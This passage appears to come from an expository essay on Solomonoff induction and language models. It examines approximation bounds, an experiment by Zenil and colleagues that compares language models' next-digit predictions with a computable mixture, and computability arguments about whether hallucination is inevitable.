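The second term is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose a source always prints the same sequence, and the mixture gives some beginning of that sequence a probability of 2^(−20). If we change the predictor to treat the 10,485 bits after this beginning as coin flips, each changed prediction adds at most one bit of divergence. But this beginning has only about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring under the mixture, so the total expected divergence stays below 0.01 bits. On the source itself, the predictor is useless for 10,485 bits in a row. Li and Teng prove that with Solomonoff-style weights, infinitely many computable sources allow a failure of this size relative to their weight.

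Averaged over sources according to their weights in the mixture, however, the extra error is only on the order of η. The same network can therefore be a very good approximation on average and a very poor one on particular sources. If a new set of tasks makes some sources up to C times as common as in training, the bound on this average error grows to the order of log C + Cη. With η = 0.01 and C = 1,000, the approximation term rises from 0.01 to 10. Li and Teng suggest that this supports adding training data for important tasks that are rare in the original data.

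These results take η as given, but η is unknown when the ideal is a mixture that nobody can compute. No program can measure how far every computable predictor's probability of a 1 is from Solomonoff's after every string. If one could, we could give it the predictor that always assigns 1 a probability of zero, and it would return Solomonoff's probability of a 1, which no program can compute.

One can sometimes prove that a model is far from M, because programs that have already printed a string give a lower bound on M. Proving that a model is close also requires a tight upper bound, which no program can compute in general.

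### A test on 177,591 programs

Zenil and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing M with a mixture small enough to compute. Their class contains 177,591 programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a block of up to five digits, and others choose each digit by a fixed rule from the previous one or two. Program lengths range from 3.58 bits for "print 1 forever" to 20.43 bits for a rule that uses the previous two digits. Each program's weight is proportional to 2^(−length), so the shortest programs get about 117,000 times the weight of the longest.

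The baseline for comparing predictors is the Krichevsky–Trofimov code (KT), extended to three digits. KT is the counting rule that MC-AIXI uses at the leaves of its trees. It ignores the order of the digits, so it learns few patterns, but it never does very badly on random data. A mixture that gives KT a weight of 0.10 can lose at most log2 10, or 3.32, bits more than KT on any sequence. Zenil and colleagues' mixture came within 0.01 bits of this limit.

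They then tested 26 versions of openly available language models, from 0.8 to 35 billion weights, by giving them sequences of digits and reading their probabilities for the next digit. After 24 digits, every model had lost more than 3.32 bits relative to KT on its worst sequence. The best had lost 4.5 bits, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. They followed six of the models to 256 digits. The loss settled between about 7 and 13 bits for the three nearest the limit and kept growing for the other three.

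This is evidence that most of the models don't behave like a mixture with a safe fallback, but the figure of 3.32 bits depends on giving KT a weight of 0.10. A mixture that gave KT a weight of 1/1000 could lose about 10 bits. As Zenil and colleagues acknowledge, the three models whose losses settled behaved like a mixture with a small weight on KT. Solomonoff's M also has a fixed limit on its loss relative to KT, but the size of that limit depends on the reference machine. A loss that kept growing forever would therefore rule out a resemblance to M, but a loss of more than 3.32 bits doesn't.

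The results also depend on how the models' probabilities are read. The models received the digits without any instructions and often put probability on tokens that were not digits. Zenil and colleagues discarded that probability, up to 83% of the total for one model, and rescaled the rest. The three models that settled were also those that had put the most probability on non-digit tokens. In addition, the same query gave slightly different probabilities when the server processed requests in batches.

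Another part of the test checked whether each model's predictions could come from a mixture of the 177,591 programs, whatever the weights. It rejected this in 80 of 91 cases. But a model fails this check if it gives some probability to continuations that no program in the class would print, and M would fail for the same reason.

They also tested whether model size has an effect. In one family of models, as size grew from 0.8 to 27 billion weights, the way loss depends on program length became more like it is in the mixture. In another family, it became less so. Most of the trend in the first family disappeared when they put a space after each digit. They conclude that they have not established an effect of size in either direction, so the popular idea that larger models come ever closer to Solomonoff induction remains open.

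A smaller experiment by Zenil and colleagues bears on whether Solomonoff's weights improve prediction. They gave several predictors the first 16 bits of each of 48 sequences and tested them on the next 64 bits. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54% right, barely better than guessing. A mixture that weighted the compatible programs by length got 65%, and one that weighted them all equally got 75%. Both mixtures had an advantage, because the programs they considered included the one that generated each sequence. Having the right hypotheses available mattered more than preferring short ones, which fits Sterkenburg's view that success depends on the choice of assumptions.

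The paper's title is therefore stronger than its results. Zenil and colleagues limit their measurements to "served language models read as next-digit predictors on this class". Their objection to Wan and Mei holds without any experiment, because a proof that does not bound the error does not establish an approximation.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use computability theory to argue that language models will always hallucinate. They treat questions and answers as strings and the truth as a computable function f from questions to answers. A model hallucinates on a question if its answer differs from the one that f gives. They prove that for any list of models that a program can produce, there is a computable f for which every model on the list hallucinates on infinitely many questions.

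The proof is similar to Putnam's argument. If the questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can define the true answer f(n) to question n as a string that none of the first n models gives. Model 7 is then wrong on question 7 and on every later question. The function f is computable because a program can run the first n models on question n and pick a string that differs from all their answers.

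The proof defines the truth in terms of the models' answers. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a truth fixed beforehand, such as the sums of whole numbers, which a short program can compute without error. For every computable f, a program that computes f answers every question correctly. Xu and colleagues rule out a single list of models that includes a correct one for every possible truth.

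If the correct answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are uncomputable, any program, including a language model, that answers all of them is wrong infinitely often. For example, if a program answered every question of the form "does program n halt?" with only finitely many mistakes, one could correct the mistakes with a table and so solve the halting problem.

Both results need infinitely many questions. A model with a context of 1,000 tokens can receive only finitely many, and some lookup table answers all of them correctly, so the theorems apply only to idealised models or systems with unlimited memory. The theorems also hold only if "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, because otherwise a model that always gave that answer would never hallucinate.

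Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance. They prove that enough training data of sufficient quality can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. Both results can be true because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that after each token, a question continues with probability 0.99. Only about 4 questions in 100,000 are longer than 1,000 tokens. A model that answered all shorter questions correctly and all longer ones wrongly would be wrong on infinitely many questions, but a user would almost never see an error.

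Their theorem counters the claim that computability makes frequent errors unavoidable, but it doesn't imply that errors will become rare in practice. A table of all questions of up to 1,000 tokens would have about 10^4699 entries, too many to store. No fixed amount of data can be enough for every subject, either. Suppose a model has seen n facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, and users ask with equal probability about 100n people. The model has data on at most 1% of them, and for the rest it can only guess or decline to answer. A list of birthdays is finite and therefore computable, so the theorem of Xu and colleagues doesn't explain these errors.
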